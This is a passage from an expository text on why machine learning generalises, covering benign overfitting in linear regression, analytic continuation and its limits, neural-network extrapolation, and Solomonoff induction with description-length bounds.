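If the three nearest examples are at distances 1, 2 and 3 and the fourth is at 4, their shares of the average are 59%, 29% and 12%. As an input approaches a training example, that example's share approaches 100%, so the rule reproduces the label exactly at the example itself. In Mitra's illustration with 50 noisy points scattered around a straight line, the fitted curve runs close to the line but has a narrow spike at every point, and new inputs rarely land on a spike. For a broad range of true functions, the expected error approaches the lowest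 possible as the number of examples grows, if k, the number of neighbours averaged, grows at a suitable rate.

The method may need a great deal of data. For functions with a limited rate of change, Mitra's formula gives the number of examples needed to come within 0.1 of the best possible error as about a million for ten inputs and 10⁵¹ for a hundred. The method can explain success with images only if images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

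Benign interpolation requires the noise to have little effect at most new inputs, but it does not require smoothness everywhere. A curve covered in spikes can be benign, though it is hardly the smoothest exact fit. Minimum-norm regression can limit the effect of the noise by spreading it thinly over many features. Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this happens in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020).

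Their condition concerns the variance of the inputs in different directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … from the largest down. Leaving out the k largest, they define two *effective ranks* for the rest:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let m be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a fixed multiple of n, the number of examples. For well-behaved inputs, such as Gaussian ones, noise of variance σ² then adds an error of about

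σ² × (m/n + n/Rₘ)

up to a constant factor. Fitting the noise is harmless when both fractions are close to zero. In words, there must be few important directions compared with the number of examples, and very many unimportant ones of similar size. The unimportant directions absorb the noise, and because each takes so little, their effects on a new case nearly cancel. To learn the true relation as well, the method needs r₀ to be small compared with n, so the unimportant directions must not add up to too much variance.

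Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in 10 directions and 0.0001 in another 100,000. Then m = 10, Rₘ = 100,000, and the two fractions are 0.01 each, so the noise adds about 2% of its own variance to the error. The value of r₀ is 20, well below 1,000. If instead each variance were half the one before, rₖ would be 2 for every k and would never reach the required multiple of n, so the noise would add substantial error. Whether a preference for small norms makes exact fitting safe therefore depends on how the inputs' variance is spread across directions.

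### The missing theorem

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026), Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue that the interpolation position leaves an explanatory gap. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a class to the generalisation gap, regardless of the properties of its individual rules. Proponents of interpolation instead appeal to a property of a single rule, such as a small norm, and call it simplicity. Belkin describes the preference for such rules as a very pure form of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simplest explanation. But without a theorem connecting a rule's smoothness to its performance on new cases, calling the rule simple doesn't justify preferring it.

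Smoothness also depends on how we describe the inputs. In the earlier example, the smallest exact fit predicts 0 at (2, −1). If we record the second feature in units a tenth of the size, the training input becomes (1, 20), the new case becomes (2, −10), and the smallest exact fit predicts about −2.5. The prediction changes even though the cases are the same, so anyone who prefers the smallest fit has to explain why a small norm in those particular units is a sign that the rule will generalise.

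There is in fact a theorem about single rules, in an appendix by Belkin and colleagues. Suppose that the inputs come uniformly from a cube in d dimensions, that the labels contain no noise, and that the true function f has a finite norm in a certain space of very smooth functions. With high probability, any exact fit g from that space then satisfies

largest error anywhere in the cube < A × e^(−B(n/ln n)^(1/d)) × (‖f‖ + ‖g‖)

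where A and B are constants. The smallest exact fit has the best such bound, because its norm cannot exceed that of f. This is a real connection between the norm of one rule and its error, but it assumes at the outset that the truth is smooth, which is what the critics wanted someone to justify. It is also weak when inputs have many features. With 50,000 examples, the quantity (n/ln n)^(1/d) is about 4,600 for one feature, 2.3 for ten, and 1.004 for the 2,352 numbers in a cropped CIFAR-10 image.

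Wilson thinks the puzzle was overblown, because an older kind of bound already handles it. Before seeing the data, someone gives each rule f a probability P(f), with the total at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof again uses the union bound, and divides the permitted failure probability among the rules in proportion to P. The size of the model class no longer matters. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule with P(f) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a margin of 8.3 points, and one with P(f) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has a margin of 26.3. Wilson ties P to how compressible a rule is, and cites a bound of this type that puts an upper limit of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10.

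*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* answers that such bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be ones that P favours, which is an assumption about the problem. This is correct about explanation, because the bound treats all preferences alike, and someone who gave high probability to jagged rules would get equally good margins for those. But Wilson has a better case about justification than the reply suggests. Once a favoured rule has fitted the data, the bound needs only the i.i.d. premise to hold, whether or not anyone can explain why the rule fitted.

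The bound is much weaker when an exact fit includes noise. Suppose a tenth of 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random. To reproduce all the labels, a rule must encode which 5,000 are wrong and the incorrect label given to each, which takes about 39,000 bits on average for any choice of P. That alone implies a margin of about 52 percentage points. The expected error could still be close to the unavoidable 10%, as it is in favourable cases of linear regression, but this bound would not show it.

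### Is the world smooth, or only the data?

Even if the preference for smooth rules is an assumption, that assumption might be true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers three ways to defend it.

The boldest answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He grants that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but thinks we need something like it to make sense of induction. If we cite the success of machine learning as evidence for the principle, we cannot also use the principle to explain that success. And even if Chen is right, simple laws of physics do not imply a smooth relation between the brightness of pixels and the word "dog".

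A more modest defence is that people make their datasets simple. They decide what to measure, standardise the records and throw out unclear cases, and this leaves learnable patterns even if nobody put them there on purpose. The rebuilt ImageNet test sets partly support this, since the models regained their original accuracy when Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest pictures. But selection can make a task easier without making smooth rules the right ones for it. The defence is also weaker for text from the internet, which people collect with relatively little curation.

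The remaining option is to defend the assumption one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, do this for images. They argue that the random-label experiment shows that the data matter, because the networks and their inductive biases were the same in both runs and only the labels differed. An explanation must therefore identify which features of real images suit those biases.

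Much of their evidence comes from work in the 1990s by Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. When they averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, the distribution of contrast kept the same shape, so the scenes looked statistically alike at each scale. The strength of the variation fell as a power of spatial frequency, with an exponent of 1.81. Turning every pixel pure black or pure white changed the exponent only to 1.80.

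Ruderman explained the pattern with an imaginary floor on which someone keeps dropping cardboard shapes, each painted a random shade of grey. Two points on the same shape have the same shade, while two points on different shapes usually don't. If the shapes come in a suitable range of sizes, the power law follows. Brightness in real images also changes little within an object, such as a tree trunk, and jumps at its edge. Batterman and Woodward suggest that training succeeds on images because it favours functions that are similarly smooth, with occasional sharp changes.

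They offer the last step as a conjecture, and it needs more support than they give it. Brightness varies smoothly with position within one picture, but a network's bias towards smoothness concerns how its output changes from one picture to another. The two may be connected. If neighbouring pixels are alike, shifting a photograph by one pixel changes most of its values only slightly, so a smooth rule will tend to give both versions the same label. That would explain some of the success, but not the 35-point difference between the Inception network and the single layer of 512 units, even though both fitted the same images equally well.

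The power law does not fully fit the theory of harmless noise either. Batterman and Woodward cite measurements by Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who found that the variances in several image collections fall off roughly as 1/i^(1+α), with α at most 1/2. If that pattern continued indefinitely, rₖ would be about k/α, so m would grow in proportion to the number of examples and the error added by the noise would not vanish. The theory covers linear regression on fixed features, so it doesn't establish what happens in a network that learns its own features.

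The domain-by-domain view predicts that a preference suited to photographs should do worse on a table of ages, incomes and postcodes, where neighbouring columns need not resemble each other and a small change in one entry can matter a lot. Batterman and Woodward cite comparisons from 2022 in which methods based on decision trees beat deep networks on such data. These comparisons are better evidence for the view than another success with images would be, but they do not isolate smoothness as the cause, because tables and images differ in many other ways.

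Defended this way, the preference for smooth rules resembles the facts that Norton thinks justify inductions in a particular subject. It loses the generality that Belkin hoped for but becomes measurable. A user who only needs predictions for new photographs from the same source can rely on held-back examples and doesn't need the explanation. The explanation matters more for inputs unlike any in the training data.

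## The analytic continuation argument: how far a smooth fit determines unseen values

If smoothness helps a rule predict well near its training examples, a stronger kind of smoothness might help it predict far from them too. An analytic function's exact values on a short interval determine all its other values. So if the true relation between inputs and outputs is analytic, it seems that a rule that fits the data closely enough should also predict correctly beyond them, without a theory of the mechanism.

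### The identity theorem

Analytic functions, which equal their own power series around every point, include polynomials, eˣ, sin x and most formulas in physics textbooks. Near 0, for example,

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

The coefficients of the Taylor series for sin x around 0 depend only on the function's value and derivatives at 0, so the exact values of sin x between 0 and 0.001 are enough to calculate them all. The series then gives sin x for every x, including x = 1,000.

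By the *identity theorem*, two analytic functions on the same connected domain are equal everywhere if they agree at infinitely many points that pile up around some point a of the domain. To prove this, let g be their difference. If g were not identically zero near a, its power series around a would begin with some term c(x − a)ᵐ, where c is not zero. At other points close enough to a, this term would be larger in size than all the later terms combined, so g could not be zero there. But the zeros of g pile up around a, so g must be zero everywhere near a. Repeating the argument from point to point shows that g is zero on the whole domain.

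The domain usually includes *complex numbers*, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. We can plot them as points in a plane, with the real numbers along the horizontal axis. Points off this axis where a function is undefined can limit where its series converges on the axis. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x but undefined at x = i and x = −i, so its series around 0, 1 − x² + x⁴ − …, converges only within a distance of 1 from 0. To extend the function further, we use a new series around another point in that disc, and repeat. This method goes back to Karl Weierstrass in the nineteenth century.

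The rest of the argument comes from approximation theory. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) recall in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a *compact* (closed and bounded) region. So if the true relation is analytic, a flexible method can match it as closely as we like where there are data. An analytic function has only one continuation, so continuing the fit should give the right values elsewhere.

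### Agnostic data science

No one seems to defend this whole argument, which combines approximation theory with complex analysis. Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2021) come closest in *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods*. They call data science "agnostic" because it answers questions about a phenomenon without understanding it. Their main example is the DNA microarray, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers look for a function of these measurements that gives 1 for patients with a disease and 0 for everyone else, although nobody knows how most of the measurements relate to the disease. Napoletani and colleagues describe supervised learning as fitting such a function to known cases and then extending it to new ones "by analytical continuation". They add that induction in general works this way, and that theory-based science also has to assume its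 rules will continue to hold.

In this argument, "analytical continuation" seems to mean little more than calculating the fitted function at a new input. The argument also introduces a more exact condition, *asymptotic sample-analyticity*, under which infinitely many typical sample points determine the function uniquely, provided there are enough variables. Those points are spread over the whole domain of the problem, so the condition does not guarantee anything about inputs outside the sampled region.

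Napoletani and colleagues concede that real data are finite and never single out one function. They suggest that agnostic methods succeed when they select a class of functions that all give the same answer to the question at hand. This is reasonable, but the data alone cannot select that class. They do make a claim about the domain, though a rather thin one. They expect the methods to suit biological, social and economic systems, where they think many variables depend on each other in robust ways.

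### Finitely many points

Finite data never satisfy the condition of the identity theorem. For example, the curves x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) are all analytic and pass through the same three points, but they differ everywhere else. The fitted function and the true function each have only one analytic continuation, but the two continuations may differ. Choosing the smallest exact fit selects one curve to continue, but doesn't guarantee that it is the true one.

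A limit on the function's size narrows the possibilities but does not reduce them to one. Hovsepyan (2021), in *On the optimal analytic continuation from discrete data*, worked out how much freedom remains. Suppose a function is analytic in the disc of radius 1 around 0, and the squares of its power series coefficients add up to at most 1. Before any measurement, its value at 0.8 could be as large as 1.67. Now suppose exact measurements at −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 all give zero. The function could be zero everywhere, or it could be zero at those five points and still reach 0.44 at 0.8. Because the measurements are already exact, only more points or a stronger assumption could rule out the second possibility.

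More points can also make a fit worse. In 1901 the mathematician Carl Runge studied polynomials that pass through equally spaced points on curves such as

y = 1/(1 + 25x²)

between x = −1 and x = 1. This curve is analytic and stays between 0 and 1. The polynomial through 11 equally spaced points misses it by up to 1.9, and the polynomial through 21 points by up to 60. The largest errors come near the ends of the interval, between points where the fit is exact. They arise because the function is undefined at x = 0.2i and x = −0.2i, close to the data but off the axis. Crowding the points towards the ends solves the problem, and the polynomials then approach the true curve. Runge's example involves no measurement error and no prediction outside the data range, so exact values of an analytic function do not guarantee good predictions even between the data points.

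When a function has several inputs, even infinitely many exact values may not determine it. If x₂ = 2x₁ in every training example, the rules y = x₁ and y = x₂/2 agree on the entire line that the examples cover and disagree everywhere else. But two analytic functions that agree throughout a solid region, however small, must be equal. François Chollet suggests that photographs lie on a thin curved surface within the space of all possible images. If he is right, exact outputs for the whole surface would still leave the function undetermined everywhere off it.

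### Measurement error

Suppose instead that we know a function's value at every point of a region, but only to within some small error ε. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that these values put no limit on the function's value at any point outside the region. Mathematicians call such a problem *ill-posed*.

Suppose we know an analytic function f to within a millionth throughout the disc of radius 1. The function f(x) + 0.000001xⁿ is then just as acceptable for any n, since xⁿ never exceeds 1 in size within the disc. At x = 2 the added term is about 1 for n = 20 and about 1.1 million for n = 40. The continuation argument therefore fails at the step from a close fit to a correct continuation, because two analytic functions can be almost equal in one region and very far apart in the next.

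A known bound on the function restores some control. Suppose f is analytic in a larger disc of radius R and never exceeds ½ in size there, so that two candidates can differ by at most 1. An added term εxⁿ must then be no larger than 1 at radius R, which requires n ≤ log(1/ε)/log R. At a smaller radius r, the size of the term is therefore at most

εrⁿ = ε^(1 − log r / log R)

Trefethen uses a theorem of Jacques Hadamard to show that no two candidates can differ by more. If we know f to d digits within radius 1, we know it to d × (1 − log r / log R) digits at radius r, so at r = √R we know it to d/2 digits.

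Accuracy is lost much faster if the bound holds only in a narrow strip. Trefethen considers a *half-strip* of half-width 1 that extends infinitely to the right from the segment between −i and i. The data lie only on that segment. This table applies both results to data with 12 correct digits.

| Distance beyond the data | Digits left in a disc of radius 16 | Digits left in the half-strip |
|---|---|---|
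| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

In the half-strip, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of about 15,000 over a distance of 2π (about 6.3), so getting three correct digits there requires starting with about 45,000. Weierstrass's method of moving from disc to disc reduces the number by a factor of about 26 million.

Chebfun, a program for computing with functions, approximates the natural logarithm log(1 + x²) between −1 and 1 with a polynomial of degree 38 that is accurate to about 16 digits. Trefethen reports that this polynomial is also accurate to about seven digits at x = i/2, where Chebfun had no data. But log(1 + x²) has singularities at i and −i, which limit how far the fit stays accurate in every direction. At x = 2, the true value is about 1.6, while the corresponding series cut off at degree 38 gives about 560,000.

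### Why the bound and the region act as a theory

Using Trefethen's positive results requires knowing where the function is analytic and how large it can be there. The data cannot establish either, because functions that fit equally well can take any value outside the measured region. The bound on the function's size is a global restriction, like the economists' assumption that lamp sales never rise when the price does, so it has to be justified on other grounds.

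Such a defence is sometimes available in physics. Grabovsky and Hovsepyan (2020), in *On feasibility of extrapolation of the complex electromagnetic permittivity function*, study how strongly a material polarises in electric fields of different frequencies. The response depends only on past values of the field, which makes the function analytic in half of the complex plane. The effect of past fields also fades at a certain rate, which extends that region, and the material absorbs energy, which restricts the function's sign.

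Even with all these constraints, Grabovsky and Hovsepyan plot two physically possible functions that are almost indistinguishable over the measured frequencies but separate almost immediately beyond them. Their calculations suggest that the worst-case extrapolation error is roughly a power of the measurement error, with an exponent that falls towards zero further from the data. The exponent falls more slowly for materials whose memory decays faster, because their functions are analytic in a larger region, so one can extrapolate further for these materials.

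*Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions* (Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar, 2018) gives a similar result for sharpening blurred images. An object's size limits how fast the function describing its spatial frequencies can grow. We can extrapolate that function over a range roughly proportional to the number of correct digits in the data and inversely proportional to the object's size. The data provide essentially no information beyond that range, in what the paper calls the "forbidden" region.

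These limits can be too pessimistic. As Trefethen points out, functions in real applications are often analytic everywhere except at a few points, and ratios of polynomials can then extrapolate them much further than the half-strip result suggests. But relying on this again means assuming something about the kind of function involved.

The same applies to the inputs a user chooses for a neural network. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compare sin x with the polynomial formed by the first five terms of its series, up to x⁹. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. They prove a limit on how reliably any test can use noisy data to tell two such functions apart. With 100 examples spread evenly between −π and π and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no test can guarantee more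 than a 53% chance of picking the right function. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 77%.

They then trained the same type of network twice on exact values of sin x between −π and π. With x as the input, the typical error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. With sin x and cos x as the inputs, the typical error was 0.3% in both ranges. The second task is very easy because one of the inputs is the answer, but it isolates the effect of assuming a repeating pattern. The second network's error between π and 3π was 99.8% when measured against the polynomial instead of the sine.

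Pretrained models behave similarly. Switching to the periodic inputs reduced the error of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, from 226% to 0.1% without changing its weights. TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued the curve roughly as a sine even when the data came from the polynomial. Its training had evidently biased it toward repeating patterns, which helps only when the pattern does repeat.

### Relations that change course

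A function can be smooth without being analytic. Let f(x) be 0 when x is zero or negative, and e^(−1/x) when x is positive. Its derivatives of every order exist everywhere, and at x = 0 they are all zero. Someone with exact values for every negative x would continue with zero, but f(1) is about 0.37. The departure from zero is hard to notice at first, since f(0.05) is about two billionths. No finite set of data can show that a relation is analytic, because both analytic functions and smooth non-analytic ones will always fit it.

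Phase transitions raise the same difficulty in practice. At normal pressure, the density of water falls by about 4% between 20°C and 100°C, then by a factor of about 1,600 when the water boils. A smooth curve fitted to the liquid's density continues past 100°C without a jump. There it describes superheated water that has not yet boiled, but badly overestimates the density of steam.

Strictly speaking, a finite number of molecules may produce a function that is analytic but extremely steep. A simple model is

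share in the new state = 1/(1 + e^(−N(x − 1)))

where N is the number of molecules that change together. For N = 1,000, the share is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = 0.9 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1.1. Detecting the coming change from data below 0.9 would take more than 40 decimal places. The function's nearest trouble spots are only 0.003 away from the axis, so the corridor in which it is analytic is very narrow. In 1952 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee explained phase transitions in a similar way, by trouble spots that close in on the axis as the number of particles grows.

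An outside change can also break a smooth record. Le Mouël and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that carries information forward through time, on the motion of an oscillator driven by a steady periodic force. When they changed the force's strength and frequency, the network's predictions gradually drifted from the true motion. In their view, the network had learned the pattern of the observations but missed the law behind them. They may be right, but the test does not clearly show it, because the network was running on its own past predictions, and a physicist with the right equation would also have failed without being told about the new force. Because the change was abrupt, no continuation of the earlier record, analytic or otherwise, could have predicted the later motion.

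### How networks behave away from the data

A trained network can calculate an output for any input, but far from the training data that output depends mostly on the network's *activation function*, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, using three common activation functions. *ReLU* gives zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, *GELU* is a rounded version of ReLU, and *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly. The ReLU figure below assumes that the network continues along the tangent at x = 3.

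| Activation | Analytic? | Behaviour far from the data | Approximate output at x = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Straight line | 1,190 |
| GELU | Yes | Nearly straight line | 1,100 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Levels off | 20 to 23 |
| True function, x² | Yes | Keeps getting steeper | 40,000 |

The GELU network is a counterexample to the continuation argument. The network and the true function, x², are both analytic and nearly equal over the whole training range, yet at x = 200 the network's output is less than 3% of the true value. The error is much smaller close to the data. The tangent at x = 3 is 6x − 9, which falls short of x² by (x − 3)², so its error is 0.01 at x = 3.1 and 9 at x = 6. A smooth fit stays accurate for some distance beyond the data, but that distance depends on how sharply the true function bends, which again the user has to know.

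These results agree with earlier theory. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, trained in infinitely small steps, approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) shows that the output of a network with one input, one output and S-shaped activations approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side. The speed depends on the trained weights, so the output may start to level off only some way beyond the data.

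Networks extrapolate well when the true function has the form they tend towards. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks continue straight-line relations correctly if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, but much less well if, for example, some inputs are always positive in training. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs could continue a quadratic, but a four-layer one could not, because stacking layers produces higher powers.

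Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model extrapolates only if it can represent the true mechanism exactly and the data reveal which version of that mechanism is correct. For example, a ReLU network can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but if trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven. Their conclusion seems right for predictions arbitrarily far from the data, but it is too strict for nearby ones, as the small error at x = 3.1 shows.

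Networks with many inputs often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as corrupted photographs and sketches. The outputs tended to drift towards the best constant prediction, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this means giving each label a probability equal to its share of the training examples. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so terms that do not depend on the input dominated the output. The researchers also found exceptions, including *adversarial* inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

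A drift towards a constant does not bring the prediction closer to the truth, and Rocha and colleagues warn that a plausible constant may arouse less suspicion than a wildly wrong number. Kang and colleagues use the drift by arranging for the constant to be a cautious choice. They trained models to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours declining. The method needs no knowledge of the true relation, but it relies on the drift, which the researchers cannot yet fully predict.

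### New inputs in high dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues found that when data have many inputs, almost every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. Even for points along a single winding curve, which vary in only one way, the number needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. The number stayed low only when the data lay in a flat space of few dimensions.

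Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can hide the fact that a point lies outside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but the plots made many look as though they lay among the others.

Photographs outside the hull are not weighted averages of the training photographs, but they still come from the same source. A defender of the continuation argument therefore cannot cite a network's accuracy on them as evidence that it would continue its fit correctly under conditions that the source never produces.

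## The universal simplicity position: prefer short descriptions

Assumptions about smoothness, analyticity or known mechanisms have to suit the particular problem. Advocates of universal simplicity want one assumption for every field, that shorter descriptions deserve more trust. Ray Solomonoff turned this form of Occam's razor into a prediction method in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous.

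### Simplicity as program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs them. A million breakfast verdicts that alternate between "tasty" and "not tasty" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A million verdicts chosen by tossing a coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs are at most n − k bits long, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^(k−1) of all n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 have a program at least 11 bits shorter.

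No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits, but that string would then have a short description, which is a contradiction. An upper limit is still possible, because a string's complexity is at most the combined length of a compressed version and the program that unpacks it.

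*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to reinterpret the no-free-lunch theorems. A classifier that gives probabilities can also compress labels, since a standard code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a label that the classifier gave probability p. Listing 50,000 labels from ten equally common categories takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gives every true label a probability of 90%, the code needs only about 7,600 bits, plus a description of the classifier. Any such classifier smaller than about 20 kilobytes therefore compresses the labels.

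Random labels can almost never be compressed, so no classifier of limited size can do much better than chance on a large enough set of them. Wolpert's average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over data that nobody could learn from. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, which rules out with very high confidence that those labels were drawn uniformly at random.

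### Predicting with every program at once

*Solomonoff induction* takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs instead of choosing the single shortest one. Each program reads the sequence so far and gives probabilities for the next item. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the starting weight. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, because 2^(−ℓ) is the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

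A miniature version has only three predictors. Suppose the verdicts on six mornings alternate, starting with "tasty".

| Predictor | Starting weight | Probability given to the six verdicts | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of "tasty" every day | 50% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 90% sure that verdicts alternate | 25% | 53.1% | 96.9% |
| 50% for either verdict | 25% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

To get the last column, we multiply each starting weight by the probability next to it and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The mixture then gives "tasty" a probability of 89% on the seventh morning, even though it started with half its weight on a predictor that did badly.

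### The regret bound

The *log loss* of a prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 99% gives about 0.01 bits, and 1% gives 6.6 bits. Over a whole sequence x, the losses add up to log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the product of the predictor's successive probabilities. *Regret* is the mixture's total loss minus the total loss of the predictor it is compared with.

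The mixture gives the sequence the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

where wᵢ is the starting weight of predictor i. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, wᵢνᵢ(x). As Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction*, taking logarithms is then enough to bound the regret:

log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

In the breakfast example, the mixture's total loss is 2.87 bits and the alternating predictor's is 0.91. The regret is 1.95 bits, just under the limit of log₂ 4 = 2.

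A predictor with a 100-bit description has a weight of 2^(−100), so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that predictor's, however long the sequence is. If the predictor is always certain and always right, the mixture can give a wrong answer more probability than the right one at most 100 times, since each such mistake adds at least one bit to its loss.

This bound holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses, whereas the guarantees of statistical learning theory need i.i.d. cases. A related result says that if a computable random process generates the data, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most about the length of the process's description. Ebtekar and colleagues put less weight on this result because a learner has no prior bound on how complex the world is.

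### Description length and a single rule

Most practitioners use one fitted rule and not a mixture. Wilson covers this case by applying Solomonoff's weights to the older bound that gives every rule a probability P(f) in advance. If P(f) is 2 to the power of minus the rule's description length, the size C of a compressed file that stores the rule, in bits, can stand in for that length:

expected error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

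With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a one-kilobyte file gives a margin of 23.6 percentage points. For a network with millions of weights, the guarantee is useful only if the network compresses very well. Wilson reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do, so the bound can improve as networks grow. The bound requires independent examples.

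Wilson recommends a flexible model class with a mild preference for simple rules, and tests the idea by comparing three polynomial models. One has degree 2, one has degree 15, and the third has degree 15 but penalises higher powers more. Wilson fitted each model to between 10 and 100 points from a quadratic, then did the same for a polynomial of degree 15 and a cosine. On average over 100 repetitions, the penalised model did at least as well as the other two for every curve and every number of points. That is encouraging, but all three curves suit a preference for low powers to some extent.

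### Short in which language?

The same predictor might take 100 bits to write in one programming language and 10,000 in another. The *invariance theorem* limits this difference to the length of a compiler that translates between the languages. Wilson argues that such a compiler is rarely longer than a few kilobytes, which is negligible compared with terabytes of training data.

This is a fair answer for the largest datasets but not for smaller ones. With 50,000 examples, adding a one-kilobyte compiler to a 10,000-bit rule raises its margin from 26.4 to 35.4 points. With a billion examples, the margin is below 0.3 points with or without the compiler.

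Sterkenburg's more basic worry is that the advice to prefer simple rules excludes nothing until someone has chosen a language. For any particular sequence, we can find two languages in which its complexities differ by as much as we like. We can also present any set of probabilities as a preference for simplicity by inventing a code that gives short names to whatever is probable. The reasons for choosing one language over another look very much like reasons for an ordinary inductive bias.

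### Shortness relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by abandoning absolute simplicity. They measure the length of a description relative to a learner's background information, which they call its *information vantage point*. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter again as a web address. For a reader who has memorised the play, "Text of Hamlet" is enough.

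Formally, they fix a reference computer and let every program consult a long string q that holds everything the learner already has, such as the contents of its storage and a copy of the internet. Using a language whose interpreter is in q then adds only the few bits needed to point to the interpreter. More text in q is not always better, because in a library of every possible book, the directions to one book would be as long as the book.

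Their main theorem compares the mixture that consults q with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code and x the data. Apart from a constant that depends only on the reference computer,

regret ≤ (description length of x given q) − (description length of x given both q and p)

The right-hand side is the amount of information that p contains about x beyond what is in q. To prove the bound, suppose we give a universal mixture the code p. It can then run the rival, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Giving it q as well raises its loss by at most another constant, because programs can ignore q. The regret is therefore at most the mixture's loss given q alone minus its loss given both p and q, plus a constant.

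This improves on counting the length of the rival's code. A rival might contain a gigabyte of random numbers, which would make its description enormous, but the theorem still gives a small limit because those numbers contain no information about the data. A rival could beat the mixture by about 1,000 bits on next year's results for 1,000 evenly matched games, but only if it already contained those results.

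Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that nobody can construct such a rival. A program of r bits with access to q, even one that uses random numbers, produces code with at most about r bits of new information about x on average. They conclude that no method a learner could realistically build will do much better than the mixture.

The relative version handles the language objection quite well. Goodman's speaker, whose language has "grue" and "bleen" where ours has "green" and "blue", can define "green" in a line of perhaps 100 bits. If emeralds stay green, the total loss of the speaker's mixture is therefore at most about 100 bits more than that of a predictor that always expects green. The same reasoning explains the preference for the straight line over the cubic in the nineteen-label example, since from our point of view a short program can select the line after one observation.

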